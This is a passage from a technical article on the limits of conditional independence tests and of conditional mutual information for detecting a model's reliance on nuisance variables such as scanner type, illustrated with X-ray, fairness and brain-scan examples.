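No test avoids this problem without further assumptions. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2019) proves that if T is continuous and a test's false-alarm rate is at most 5% for every conditionally independent distribution, then its chance of detecting dependence is also at most 5%. This holds for every kind of dependence and every sample size. Only T has to be continuous, so the result also applies to yes-or-no outputs and to two scanners. Tests of unconditional independence have no such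 limit, because shuffling all the cases together always gives a valid test.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. It starts with any distribution in which output and nuisance are dependent given T, and treats a trillion cases drawn from it as a new population. No two of these cases share a value of T, so within this population T determines both the output and the nuisance, which makes them conditionally independent. A valid test must therefore reject independence in at most 5% of samples from this population. A random sample of 2,000 will almost certainly not include any case twice, and a sample without repeats has the same distribution as one drawn from the original distribution. The probability of rejection can therefore differ between the new population and the original distribution by at most 2,000 × 1,999 / (2 × 10¹²), or about two in a million. The test rejects in at most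 5.0002% of samples from the original distribution, and a larger population brings this figure as close to 5% as we like.

*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives a more concrete example. Two variables each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of T plus their own noise. They look strongly dependent, and T looks irrelevant. Only someone who knew to look at that digit would find that the two variables are independent given T.

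The same device can hide dependence, which matters more for a claim of absence. Suppose half of the patients at every severity go to each of two scanners, and a predictor reports the patient's scanner number if the thirtieth digit of severity is even and the other scanner's number if it is odd. In any realistic sample, its output would look like a coin flip unrelated to the scanner, yet I(Ŷ; N | T) is 1 bit. An upper bound valid for every distribution would have to allow for this predictor, so it would almost always be at least 1 bit, even when the output really is a coin flip.

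No one expects a real model's predictions to depend on the thirtieth digit of a severity score. But the theorem implies that the data can't rule out such cases, so an analyst has to exclude them by assumption.

### Tests that are valid only in the limit

Most tests used in practice have a weaker guarantee than Shah and Peters require. For each conditionally independent distribution, their false-alarm rate eventually falls to 5% as the sample grows, but the sample size needed can be arbitrarily large, depending on the distribution. The t-test has the same weakness. Two earlier papers claimed that tests of this kind could eventually detect every conditional dependence, but their proofs were wrong.

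Sutherland (2026) proved in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* that no such test exists. For any test with this weaker guarantee and any margin, however small, there is a dependent distribution for which the test's long-run rejection rate is at most 5% plus that margin.

This is less severe than the result of Shah and Peters, because such a test can still detect many kinds of dependence. Sutherland constructs one that uses a measure of conditional dependence Δ, which runs from 0 to 1 and is zero only under conditional independence. (It is an average difference in probabilities, not mutual information.) The analyst chooses a threshold δ, and as the sample grows the probability of rejection approaches

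0.05 + 0.95 × min(1, Δ/δ).

With enough data, the test will therefore reject 52.5% of the time if the dependence is half the threshold, and every time if it reaches the threshold. An analyst could try to detect any dependence, however small, by lowering the threshold towards zero as data accumulate. Sutherland proves that if the analyst does this, some conditionally independent distribution will bring the false-alarm rate arbitrarily close to 100% at arbitrarily large sample sizes.

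A claim that the dependence is nearly absent needs a threshold, but this guarantee holds only as the test set grows without bound. An analyst with 2,000 cases cannot use it to determine whether 2,000 is enough.

### Why these tests fail in practice

According to He and colleagues, the failures people see in practice usually come from imperfect regression, and hidden digits do not explain them. Many tests resemble the generalised covariance measure, which Shah and Peters proposed as a way around their theorem. It predicts both the output and the nuisance from T, then checks whether the errors of the two predictions are correlated. The test is valid if both regressions are good enough, which roughly means that the product of their mean squared errors must shrink faster than 1/n.

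Suppose the output and the nuisance both rise steeply with severity above a certain point, and neither regression captures this. The errors of both regressions then contain part of the effect of severity, so they are correlated even if the output and the nuisance are conditionally independent. Adding test cases without changing the regressions makes a false rejection more likely, because the threshold for rejection falls while the spurious correlation remains.

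He and colleagues measured the effect with a closely related test that had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. The actual rate was 21% when the regressions and the dependence being tested involved the same coordinate of T, and 10% when they involved different coordinates.

The test can also miss real dependence, because the generalised covariance measure averages over T. In another of their examples, the correlation between the errors follows a sine curve, so it is positive for some values of T and negative for others. Its average is zero, so the measure can't detect the dependence however much data there is. A test that compares cases with similar values of T can detect it, but someone has to decide how similar the values must be. When He and colleagues chose the setting expected to give the most power, the test also tended to produce false alarms if the regressions had only 200 training cases.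 With 1,000, the false-alarm rate stayed under control at every setting.

### Assumptions that restore power

One assumption that excludes the hidden digit is smoothness, which means that patients of similar severity have similar chances of going to each scanner. An analyst can then sort patients into narrow bins of severity and shuffle the scanner numbers within each bin. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate is at most

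α + L · h · √(2n),

where α is the nominal rate, h is the width of the bins, and L limits how fast the distribution of the nuisance can change with T. The guarantee is very cautious. With 2,000 cases, L = 1 and severity between 0 and 1, keeping the excess below one percentage point would take more than 6,000 bins, which would leave most cases with no one to trade places with.

*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) proves stronger guarantees for bins chosen after looking at the values of T. The simplest version of the test sorts the cases by severity, pairs each one with its neighbour, and randomly swaps the nuisance values within pairs. Under smoothness assumptions, even bins of two lose only a limited amount of power compared with the best possible test.

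Even under smoothness assumptions, detecting small effects takes many cases. For a discrete output and nuisance, *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (2020) gives a test that, with n cases, detects departures from conditional independence of size n^(−2/5), up to a constant. Detecting a departure half as large therefore takes 2^(5/2), or about 5.7, times as many cases.

The other common assumption is that the distribution of N given T is known. If a hospital assigns patients to scanners by lottery, with published odds that depend on severity, an analyst can redraw every patient's scanner from those odds and compare the real data with the redrawn data. This test is valid at any sample size, even if T is continuous, and it assumes nothing about how the predictor works. Most datasets have no such lottery, so the analyst must estimate the odds.

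### Confounders in brain scans

Spisak built a test for predictive models on this idea, the partial confounder test. Its null hypothesis is that the model's output is independent of a confounder (the nuisance) given the target (the label). It has four steps:

1. Fit a model of how the confounder is distributed given the target.
2. Draw many permutations of the confounder, favouring those in which each person receives a value that is plausible for their target.
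3. For the real data and for each permutation, compute R², the share of variance that the output and the confounder have in common.
4. Take as the p-value the fraction of permutations whose R² is at least as high as the real one.

In the X-ray example, the test can freely swap the scanner numbers of two diseased patients. It can also swap those of a diseased patient from scanner 1 and a healthy patient from scanner 0, but the new arrangement is only (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.9), or 1/81, as likely as the old one. Spisak (2022) explains in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* that the permuted values keep their association with the target but lose any further association with the output. The test doesn't require retraining the model or making any assumption about the distribution of the output, which is usually the hardest of the three variables to model.

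In simulations, the false-alarm rate of Spisak's test stayed near 5% unless the distributions were extremely far from normal. A more conventional test, the partial Spearman correlation, produced too many false alarms after even slight departures from normality or linearity. When a confounder explained about 4% of the output's variance, Spisak's test detected it 94–100% of the time with 1,000 cases but only 17–54% of the time with 100. A failure to reject with 100 cases would therefore be weak evidence that such an effect is absent.

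Spisak then applied the test to the autism model described earlier and to one that predicts intelligence scores from brain scans. With uncorrected data, the test detected bias from all four confounders (p < 0.0001). The table shows the results after two corrections. Feature regression subtracts the part of each brain feature that the confounder predicts, and COMBAT harmonizes data from different sites or batches.

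| Prediction | Confounder | R² between output and confounder, uncorrected | R² after feature regression | p after feature regression | p after COMBAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Scan date | 0.071 | 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Intelligence | Age | 0.034 | 0.004 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Autism | Imaging centre | 0.169 | 0.042 | 0.04 | 0.009 |
| Autism | Head motion | 0.111 | 0.359 | < 0.0001 | 0.59 |

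Neither correction fully removed the imaging-centre bias. Feature regression made the association with head motion more than three times as strong and reversed its direction. The variance that the output shared with the diagnosis also fell, from 12.6% to 2%. Spisak suggests that motion is related to autism, so subtracting its effect also removed much of the real signal.

For intelligence, Spisak concludes that any remaining bias is "very safely negligible" because the test has high power with 999 people. This is a better argument than non-rejection alone, because a test that almost always detects a 4% effect gives good evidence against an effect of that size, provided the simulations resemble the brain data. If the variables were jointly Gaussian and the 4% were a squared partial correlation, this would bound the conditional mutual information at about 0.03 bits. But the simulations included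 no effects between zero and 4%, so they do not show that the test would have detected a 1% effect. Whether 4% is negligible depends on what the predictions are for.

Feature regression also raised the variance the predictions shared with measured intelligence, from 9.5% to 10.5% when correcting for scan date and 11.4% when correcting for age. *Confound-leakage* warns that removing a confounder can leak information about the target into the features, and advises investigating whenever performance improves after the correction.

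Spisak's full confounder test permutes the target instead of the confounder. Its null hypothesis is that the output is independent of the target given the confounder, which would mean the confounder accounts for all the model's predictive performance. Predictor B satisfies this hypothesis exactly. The test rejected the hypothesis for every brain-scan model except the autism model with motion regressed out (p = 0.1). Spisak infers that motion may drive that model almost exclusively. The small amount of variance it shares with the diagnosis makes this plausible, but the p-value alone does not establish it.

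*Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* uses UK Biobank data and applies both tests with a threshold of 0.05. A p-value below the threshold indicates bias in the partial test, but in the full test it indicates that the confounder does not fully drive the model. Because the full test's reassuring result is a rejection, the threshold limits the rate of false reassurance to 5%. The partial test has no such limit, because its reassuring result is a failure to reject, which a small enough sample will produce for almost any model.

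## When does a value near zero hide heavy reliance?

Even if we know the joint distribution of output, nuisance and task variables exactly, I(Ŷ; N | T) can be zero or close to it for a predictor whose output would change on every input if the nuisance changed.

### A nuisance that barely varies

Predictor B outputs only the scanner number, so its conditional mutual information always equals the maximum, H(N | Y). That maximum falls as the scanner number matches the label more often, even though B's behavior doesn't change.

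| Scanner agrees with label | B's accuracy | I(Ŷ; N ∣ Y) for B, in bits | Outputs that would change on the other scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.469 | 100% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.081 | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% |

In all three rows, B would flag every patient if the hospital sent everyone to scanner 1, even though its accuracy rises and its measured dependence falls as agreement increases. At 100% agreement, the measure is zero for any predictor, because the scanner number never varies among patients with the same label.

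Values from different datasets can also rank predictors in the wrong order. Suppose a predictor copies the scanner number for a random half of the images and behaves like A for the rest. It scores 0.112 bits at 90% agreement, more than B scores at 99%, even though B copies the scanner number for every image.

The ceiling is lowest when the shortcut helps the model most. If the scanner matches the label in 99% of training images, a model gains a lot by using the marker, but its value on a test set from the same source cannot exceed 0.081 bits.

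Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, use a case like this to argue that conditional mutual information is not a suitable measure of causal strength in general. In their example, the cause is an exact copy of the variable being held fixed, so the conditional mutual information between cause and effect is zero, however strongly the cause influences the effect. B at 100% agreement is the same case, with the scanner as the cause, the output as the effect and the label as the fixed variable.

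Janzing and colleagues designed their own measure to satisfy five postulates about causal strength. It cuts the arrow from cause to effect, so B would receive a scanner number drawn at random from the whole archive instead of the patient's own. The strength of the arrow is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original distribution and the one after the cut. They prove that this divergence equals the conditional mutual information plus a second term, which is never negative. For B the total is always 1 bit. The two terms are, in that order, 0.469 and 0.531 bits at 90% agreement, 0.081 and 0.919 at 99%, and 0 and 1 at 100%.

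An example from earlier work involves time series. Transfer entropy is the conditional mutual information between one series' past and another's present, given the second series' own past. When two series each copy the other's latest value at every step, each value equals the same series' value from two steps before. Each series' own past therefore predicts its present perfectly, and the transfer entropy is zero in both directions, even though each series entirely determines the other.

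### Dividing by the ceiling

One remedy is to divide the value by its maximum. In *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020) measure violations of separation by I(Ŷ; N | Y) / H(N | Y), which runs from 0 to 1. B scores 1 at both 90% and 99% agreement, but at 100% the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. Steinberg and colleagues therefore treat a score of 1 as maximally unfair only if H(N | Y) is above zero.

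The ratio is the share of the remaining uncertainty about the nuisance that the output removes, which differs from the share of outputs that depend on the nuisance. Predictor D copies the scanner for 10% of images, but its ratio is only 0.013 at 90% agreement. The predictor that copies the scanner for half of the images has a ratio of 0.24 at 90% agreement and 0.17 at 99%, although it behaves the same way in both cases. Dividing by the ceiling removes the effect of the dataset completely for B, but only partly for predictors that rely on the scanner some of the time.

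Steinberg and colleagues tested the ratio on simulated scores for 1,000 people in two groups. It was 0.89 when the groups' scores had different average errors, 0.32 when only the spread of the errors differed, and −0.006 when the scores were fair. They drew the group independently of the target, so the ceiling was about 0.88 bits. The results therefore do not show how well the ratio works when the ceiling is close to zero, where it is most needed. In a real sample, an estimation error of 0.01 bits would change the ratio by 0.02 if the ceiling were 0.469 bits, but by 0.12 if it were 0.081.

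### Changes that cancel

A high ceiling does not rule out hidden reliance. Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, describe a company that shows an advertisement for a software job to men whose coding skill is above a threshold and to women whose skill is below it. Suppose that half of the men and half of the women are above the threshold:

| | Skill above threshold | Skill below threshold |
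|---|---|---|
| Men | See the ad | Do not see it |
| Women | Do not see it | See the ad |

Suppose a predictor shows a job ad to half of the men and half of the women, but never to the women best suited to the job, and would reverse every decision if the person's gender were different. The mutual information between its decisions and gender is zero because men and women see the ad at the same rate, even though every decision depends on gender.

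Let N = 1 for women, let U = 1 for skill above the threshold, and let Ŷ = N XOR U, which is 1 when exactly one of N and U is 1. If U is a fair coin independent of the pair (N, Y), where Y is the label, then Ŷ is 1 half the time at every combination of N and Y. So I(Ŷ; N | Y) = 0, even though changing N with U fixed always flips the output.

Also conditioning on U reveals the reliance. Above the threshold, every man sees the ad and no woman does; below it, the pattern reverses. If there are as many men as women, I(Ŷ; N | U) is 1 bit, the full entropy of gender. For a predictor that computed N XOR U from the X-rays, conditioning on U as well as the label would raise the value from 0 to 0.469 bits, the maximum possible in that archive.

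Dutta and colleagues define the total disparity as I(Ŷ; N | U), where N is the attribute and U now stands for all the other variables that determine the output. They prove that the total is zero if and only if the attribute has no counterfactual influence on the output. The part that appears in I(Ŷ; N) is "statistically visible", and the rest is masked. In the job ad example, the visible disparity is 0 and the masked disparity is 1 bit. Calculating the total generally requires a causal model that includes every variable in U, and auditors rarely have one.

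This example is easy to fix because coding skill belongs in T anyway. It would be much harder to find a mask that nobody would think of as a task variable, such as the time of day of a scan. The harm also depends on what the mask is. If U were a coin the company tossed for each person, everyone would have the same chance of seeing the ad. Dutta and colleagues' earlier measure did not count such a case as discrimination, but it also missed masking by a real feature, such as coding skill, if that feature was not on the list of legitimate requirements. They designed their newer measure to include masking by such features.

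The value can be small even when the cancellation is only approximate. If 55% of each sex were above the threshold, I(Ŷ; N) would be only 0.007 bits. At 80%, it would be 0.278 bits, because 80% of the men and 20% of the women would see the ad. The company's rule is the same in each case, so a model that passes the test in one population can fail it in another.

Assigning the nuisance at random would not reveal this kind of masking. If a hospital chose each patient's scanner at random, a predictor that computed N XOR U would still flag half the patients on each machine. Janzing and colleagues reject the average causal effect as a measure of causal strength for this reason. The hospital would have to scan the same patients on both machines, or compare patients with the same U, to find the reliance.

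Assigning patients to scanners by lottery does help when the reliance is hidden by a difference between the scanners' patients. Suppose that 60% of the diseased patients on scanner 1 have severe disease, compared with 90% on scanner 0, and that nobody recorded severity. A predictor flags every severe case on both scanners, 75% of the mild cases on scanner 1, and none of the mild cases on scanner 0. It therefore flags 90% of the diseased patients on each scanner, so the dependence given the label is zero for this group. With a lottery, severe disease would be equally common on both scanners, and the flag rates would differ. Adding severity to T would also reveal the reliance.

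Natural language has the same structure as the job ad. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers sentences such as "the pizza was delicious", in which changing either the verb or the adjective can reverse the sentiment. If half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones contain a negation, neither the verb nor the adjective alone gives any information about the sentiment, even though changing either one still reverses it. Eisenstein expects this perfect balance to be vanishingly rare, because a richer grammar would have to satisfy more conditions to achieve it. This is a good reason to doubt that exact cancellation is common in text, but partial cancellation can occur without perfect balance.

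Tests based on averages have the same weakness. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) presents a reward model for mathematical answers as nearly invariant to length because its average reward hardly varied between groups of answers of different lengths (standard deviation 0.03). But a model that rewarded length in proofs and penalized it in arithmetic could produce equally flat averages. Separate averages for each kind of question would distinguish such a model from an invariant one. A cue with opposite effects in different texts could likewise fail the first stage of *UNMASK* and never reach the second.

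### Values that never occur

An archive may lack some values of the nuisance. Suppose a version of A reads the lung on images from scanners 0 and 1 but flags every image from scanner 2, whose marker covers part of the lung. The hospital has not bought scanner 2 yet, so this predictor behaves exactly like A on the archive. Its conditional mutual information there is zero, and the ceiling of 0.469 bits does not reveal its dependence on the scanner.

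If scanner 2 later took half of the images for each label, the conditional mutual information would rise to 0.405 bits without any change in the model. If scanner 2 took one image in a thousand, it would be about 0.002 bits, because the measure weights each nuisance value by how often it occurs.

Janzing and colleagues note that observational data cannot reveal the effect of combinations of causes that never occur, even if the causal graph is known. They also discuss channel capacity, the highest mutual information that any distribution of the cause could produce. Capacity measures the cause's potential influence, while mutual information measures its influence at the observed frequencies. For the scanner's effect on B's output, the capacity is 1 bit however closely scanner and label agree. Janzing and colleagues prefer mutual information, partly because the effects of rare values are hard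 to estimate. If a scanner is missing from the data, an analyst could estimate the capacity only by running the predictor on new images.

### How many outputs could change?

Fawkes and Evans investigated what conditional independence implies about individual outputs. With a yes-or-no output and two scanners, there are only four kinds of image: the predictor flags it on both scanners, on neither, only on scanner 1, or only on scanner 0. Suppose the predictor leaves a share p of the images unflagged on each scanner, so that output and scanner are independent. Let λ be the share that it flags on neither. The share that it flags only on scanner 1 is then p − λ, as is the share that it flags only on scanner 0, and it flags the remaining 1 − 2p + λ on both. The share of outputs that would stay the same on the other scanner is

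λ + (1 − 2p + λ) = 1 − 2p + 2λ.

If p = 0.5, this is 2λ, and λ can be anything from 0 to 0.5.

| Kind of image | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged on neither scanner | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Flagged on both | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Flagged only on scanner 1 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Flagged only on scanner 0 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| **Output unchanged on the other scanner** | **0%** | **50%** | **100%** |

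The first column is N XOR U. In every column the predictor flags half of the images from each scanner, so data with one scan per patient cannot distinguish the columns. Fawkes and Evans then add any number of other variables that are independent of these two. The larger model satisfies every independence that these variables could satisfy, yet the share of unchanged outputs can still be anything from 0 to 1, so no set of independences implies any bound on that share.

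However, error rates can limit how much reliance a value near zero hides. Suppose a predictor flags 90% of the diseased patients on each scanner, and only the label links the choice of scanner to the other things the predictor reads. Switching scanners can change a diseased patient's output only if the predictor misses that patient on one of the two machines. It misses 10% on each, so at most 20% of these outputs can change. In the formula, p = 0.1 and the unchanged share is at least 80%. A value near zero therefore cannot hide as much reliance in an accurate yes-or-no predictor as it does in the job ad example, as long as patients with each label went to both scanners and the assumption about the choice of scanner holds.

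This argument does not limit how far a continuous score can move. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, gives an example in response to a 2023 paper that claimed counterfactual fairness and demographic parity were equivalent. A measurement is normally distributed in each of two groups, with different means and spreads. The predictor subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so its scores have the same distribution in both groups. Whether a person would have had the same score in the other group depends on ρ, the correlation between their measurement in one group and the one they would have had in the other. If ρ = 1, the score is the same. If ρ = 0.5, someone who scores 1 would score 0.5 on average in the other group, with a standard deviation of 0.87.

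Researchers cannot estimate ρ from data in which each person belongs to only one group. The same problem arises when they standardize image features separately for each scanner. In that case they could estimate ρ by scanning some people on two scanners, but no comparable experiment exists for race.

Fawkes and Evans also prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a predictor is exactly invariant only if it ignores every input that the nuisance affects. If the scanner affects every pixel, only constant predictors remain. "Almost all" means that the exceptions would have zero probability if the model's parameters were drawn at random. In one such exception, the nuisance adds exactly 2 to a whole number, and the output depends only on whether the number is even. Because a predictor that changes on even one image in a million is not exactly invariant, the theorem is a stronger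 objection to certifying perfect invariance than to using the measure to look for heavy reliance.

### What independence does guarantee

For groups of inputs, independence given T can have a causal meaning, but only if T is a valid adjustment set. T is valid if it blocks every non-causal path between nuisance and output and includes no effect of any variable through which the nuisance acts on the output. Fawkes and Evans prove that when T is valid, output and nuisance are independent given T exactly when changing the nuisance would leave the distribution of outputs the same at every value of T. In the X-ray example, the label is a valid adjustment set. If I(Ŷ; N | Y) is zero and both scanners occur within each label, moving all the diseased patients to the other scanner would not change how many of them the predictor flags, though it could change which ones.

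Some papers describe such results in seemingly stronger terms. *DISCO* (2025) proves that, under its causal graph, independence given the label makes certain counterfactual effects on the prediction zero. *SPARC* (2024) proves that a sensitive attribute has no direct effect if the conditional mutual information is zero. Results like these can hold for effects on probabilities or averages, but not for every individual, because N XOR U also satisfies the independence. Wang and colleagues also write that their method for training reward models enforces counterfactual invariance, but its penalty enforces only independence.

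Independence is still useful in practice. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) shows that if output and nuisance are independent given the label, the overall distribution of predictions depends only on the distribution of predictions for each label and how common each label is. A hospital could therefore change which patients go to which scanner without changing the predictor's accuracy. If the predictor's reliance is masked, this holds only while the mask stays balanced.

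Veitch and colleagues acknowledge the gap between independence and invariance, and attribute it to a basic limit of observational data. They argue that independence is in some sense the closest available proxy, and that enforcing it worked well in their experiments. Besides altering the spellings of "the" and "a", they swapped positive and negative adjectives in product reviews. The penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swaps. It also made models more accurate when the link between sentiment and label changed, though slightly less accurate on data like the training set. In a separate test, models judged whether one sentence contradicts another, with the presence of words such as "not" as the nuisance. The penalty within labels raised accuracy in the worst group, but the overall penalty brought no improvement.

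These experiments show that the penalty can reduce reliance, which the theorem of Fawkes and Evans does not rule out. The penalty may have worked because a text model can lower it more easily by ignoring a cue than by learning a second feature that cancels it. Veitch and colleagues still had to edit the texts to confirm the improvement, because the independence alone could not confirm it. Their results support a training method on a few datasets, but they do not show that a low value rules out reliance in a model trained another way.

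Anthis and Veitch prove that in suitable causal graphs, a predictor is counterfactually fair if and only if it satisfies the matching independence. The proof assumes faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel. This assumption rules out masking. Their experiments also test only whether fairness implies independence, not the converse.

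Faithfulness is harder to defend when training was designed to produce the independence. Silva points out that an analyst who fits a linear predictor constrained to be independent of an attribute may deliberately make the attribute's direct effect cancel its effect through another input. The resulting predictor is fair to each individual only if the attribute shifts that input by the same amount for everyone, and the dataset can look the same whether or not it does.

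## When is the value positive without any reliance?

A predictor that doesn't use the scanner at all can still have a positive I(Ŷ; N | T), even if the analyst knows the joint distribution exactly. This happens when T omits something the predictor can legitimately use, when some recorded labels are wrong, or when T contains a variable that the scanner affects.

### Task content that the label omits

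Suppose half of all patients have the disease, and half of those have it severely. The hospital sends 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones to scanner 1, perhaps because that scanner is in the emergency department. A predictor flags only the severe cases. With 2,000 patients, the diseased half looks like this:

| Diseased patients | Scanner 1 | Scanner 0 | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 100 | All |
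| Mild | 100 | 400 | None |

The predictor flags 80% of the diseased patients on scanner 1 and 20% of those on scanner 0. Among diseased patients, output and scanner share 1 − h(0.2) = 0.278 bits. The predictor never flags a healthy patient, so the healthy half contributes nothing, and I(Ŷ; N | Y) is half of 0.278, or 0.139 bits. Yet rescanning the patients on the other machine would not change any output. If T also includes severity, the measure falls to zero.

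The value falls to zero only if severity is recorded accurately. If the recorded grade were wrong for a random 10% of the diseased patients, 0.052 bits would remain.

The omitted variable may also be a second nuisance. In *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory*, Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover (2022) imagine a university that has two identical course scores for each applicant, both of which depend on ability and on a protected attribute. The university uses only one score, but its decisions are equally associated with both. They therefore call a feature's contribution, as measured from such data, "potential". Similarly, a predictor that reads the technician's initials in the corner of an X-ray will seem to depend on the scanner if each technician works mostly on one machine. The predictor doesn't rely on the scanner, but it is still flawed because it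 relies on the initials.

### Wrong labels

Now suppose that a predictor is right about every patient, the scanner agrees with the true diagnosis in 90% of cases, and the recorded labels are wrong for a random 10% of patients. Among 1,000 patients recorded as diseased, 900 really are, of whom 810 were on scanner 1 and 90 on scanner 0. The other 100 are healthy, of whom 10 were on scanner 1 and 90 on scanner 0. So among patients recorded as diseased, the predictor flags 810 of the 820 from scanner 1, but only 90 of the 180 from scanner 0.

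Anyone who trusted the labels would conclude that the predictor misses half of the disease on scanner 0. In fact every patient it "misses" is healthy. The scanner number agrees with the recorded label in 82% of cases and with the output in 90%, and once the output is known, the recorded label adds nothing about the scanner. The measure is therefore

I(Ŷ; N | Y) = h(0.18) − h(0.1) = 0.211 bits.

A lower error rate helps, but not as much as one might hope:

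| Labels that are wrong | I(Ŷ; N ∣ Y) for a perfect predictor |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.025 bits |
| 5% | 0.115 bits |
| 10% | 0.211 bits |

Even 0.025 bits is far above the 0.0007 bits that chance would produce with 2,000 images, so the value would be statistically significant although the predictor doesn't rely on the scanner. Better predictors can also produce this false alarm. On the same faulty labels, the perfect predictor would have a higher value than Predictor A, whose errors are unrelated to the scanner.

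The measure can also be zero when a model does rely on the nuisance, if the errors in the labels vary with the nuisance. Dutta and colleagues describe a company whose past hiring scores were the sum of a coding test and an aptitude test, where the aptitude test favoured one gender. If a model reproduces those scores exactly, I(Ŷ; N | Y) is zero, although the model's output would change with the applicant's gender.

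In both the severity and wrong-label examples, the scanner is associated with a real property of the patient, and conditioning on the recorded label only partly blocks the path through that property. Conditioning on more accurate task variables would fix both cases.

### Task variables that the nuisance affects

Adding a variable to T can also create the problem. Suppose every patient has a spot in the lung that is either denser than the tissue around it (U = 1) or less dense (U = 0). Scanner 0 saves ordinary images, in which dense spots look bright, and scanner 1 saves negatives, in which they look dark. The predictor corrects for this and outputs the density, so Ŷ = U. The density U and the scanner N are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, so I(Ŷ; N) is zero.

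An analyst now sets T to whether the spot looks bright in the stored image, which is N XOR U. Among the bright spots, all the dense ones come from scanner 0 and all the others from scanner 1. Among the dark spots, the reverse is true. Given T, the output therefore determines the scanner, and I(Ŷ; N | T) is 1 bit, even though the scanner has no effect on the output. Conditioning on T creates this dependence because brightness is a collider, caused by both density and scanner.

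The effect can also occur without an exact XOR. In a hiring example from Dutta and colleagues, ability is 0 or 1 and a coding test gives one gender, here men, an extra point. The company doesn't trust the test, so it studies each applicant's code and hires on ability alone. Among applicants who scored 1, the women have ability 1 and the men have ability 0, so the company hires all of the women and none of the men. With equal numbers in each combination of gender and ability, I(Ŷ; N | T) is 0.5 bits when T is the test score. Correcting the test's bias in favour of men therefore makes the company look biased against them under this measure.

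This problem can arise with any task variable computed from the input, such as a severity score that software derives from the same X-ray. A severity grade from a blood test would be safer, because the scanner cannot affect it.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, separates the collider example from the other two. It divides the information that two sources carry about a target into redundant, synergistic and unique parts. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the first two with a pair of letters. If both letters contain the same message, the information is redundant. If one contains an encrypted message and the other the key, the information is synergistic, because neither letter reveals anything alone. Unique information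 is what one source provides and the other does not.

Here the target is the nuisance, and the sources are the output and the task variables:

I(N; (Ŷ, T)) = unique to Ŷ + unique to T + redundant + synergistic.

Two further equations link the parts to familiar quantities:

I(Ŷ; N) = unique to Ŷ + redundant

I(Ŷ; N | T) = unique to Ŷ + synergistic.

Conditioning on T therefore removes the redundant part and adds the synergistic part, which is why it can lower or raise the mutual information.

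There are four unknown parts but only three independent equations (the third is the one for I(N; T)), so one part needs its own definition. Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, start from a bet. Someone has to act on a guess about N and may look at either Ŷ or T, but not both. If T is at least as useful as Ŷ for every possible set of actions and rewards, then Ŷ has no unique information about N. Whether this is so depends only on how N is related to Ŷ and how N is related to T, since the person never sees Ŷ and T together. They therefore require unique information to depend only on those two pairwise distributions, and define it as

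min over Q of I_Q(Ŷ; N | T),

where Q ranges over all joint distributions that have the same distribution of (N, Ŷ) and the same distribution of (N, T) as the real data.

In the example with the negatives, N, Ŷ and T are fair coins, and N is independent of Ŷ and of T. One permitted Q makes all three variables independent, so the conditional mutual information under that Q is zero. The unique information is therefore zero, and the whole bit is synergistic.

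*On extractable shared information* (2017) gives an equivalent test for zero, based on a theorem of Blackwell's. The output has no unique information exactly when adding noise to T can produce an imitation of the output that has the same relationship to N. For the negatives, a coin toss is such an imitation. With the wrong labels, no imitation works, because the output agrees with the scanner 90% of the time, the recorded label agrees with the scanner only 82% of the time, and adding noise to the label cannot raise that figure.

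The table compares the three false alarms with two predictors that do rely on the nuisance. For the severity example, it assumes the healthy patients are split evenly between the scanners.

| Example | I(Ŷ; N ∣ T) | Unique to Ŷ | Synergistic | Outputs that N would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted severity | 0.139 | 0.091 | 0.048 | None |
| Wrong labels | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0 | None |
| Negatives | 1 | 0 | 1 | None |
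| Predictor B | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 | All |
| Job ad, given skill | 1 | 0 | 1 | All |

Unique information removes the false alarm for the negatives, reduces the one for severity and leaves the one for the wrong labels unchanged. It also misses the job ad example, because it cannot exceed I(Ŷ; N), which is zero whenever masking is complete.

Dutta and colleagues prove that unique information is zero whenever the attribute has no influence on the output. The first two rows do not contradict this, because the proof assumes that the attribute is independent of the other causes of the features. That assumption may be reasonable when the attribute is sex, but not when it is a scanner to which doctors send the severe cases. If the scanner were independent of the patients' true condition, neither the omitted severity nor the random label errors would have raised I(Ŷ; N | Y) above zero. Of the three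 problems, unique information solves only the collider.

### Reading the measure as a flow

*Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2016) argues against interpreting transfer entropy, which applies conditional mutual information to time series, as a flow of information. The same objection applies to describing I(Ŷ; N | T) as the information that flows from the nuisance to the output once the contribution of T has been removed.

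In their first example, one series consists of fair coin tosses, and each value of a second series is the XOR of the previous values of both. Given the second series' past, the past coin tosses provide 1 bit about the second series' present value. Given the past coin tosses, the second series' past also provides 1 bit. Neither past provides any information alone. The present value contains only 1 bit in total, so the two pasts provide that bit jointly rather than one bit each.

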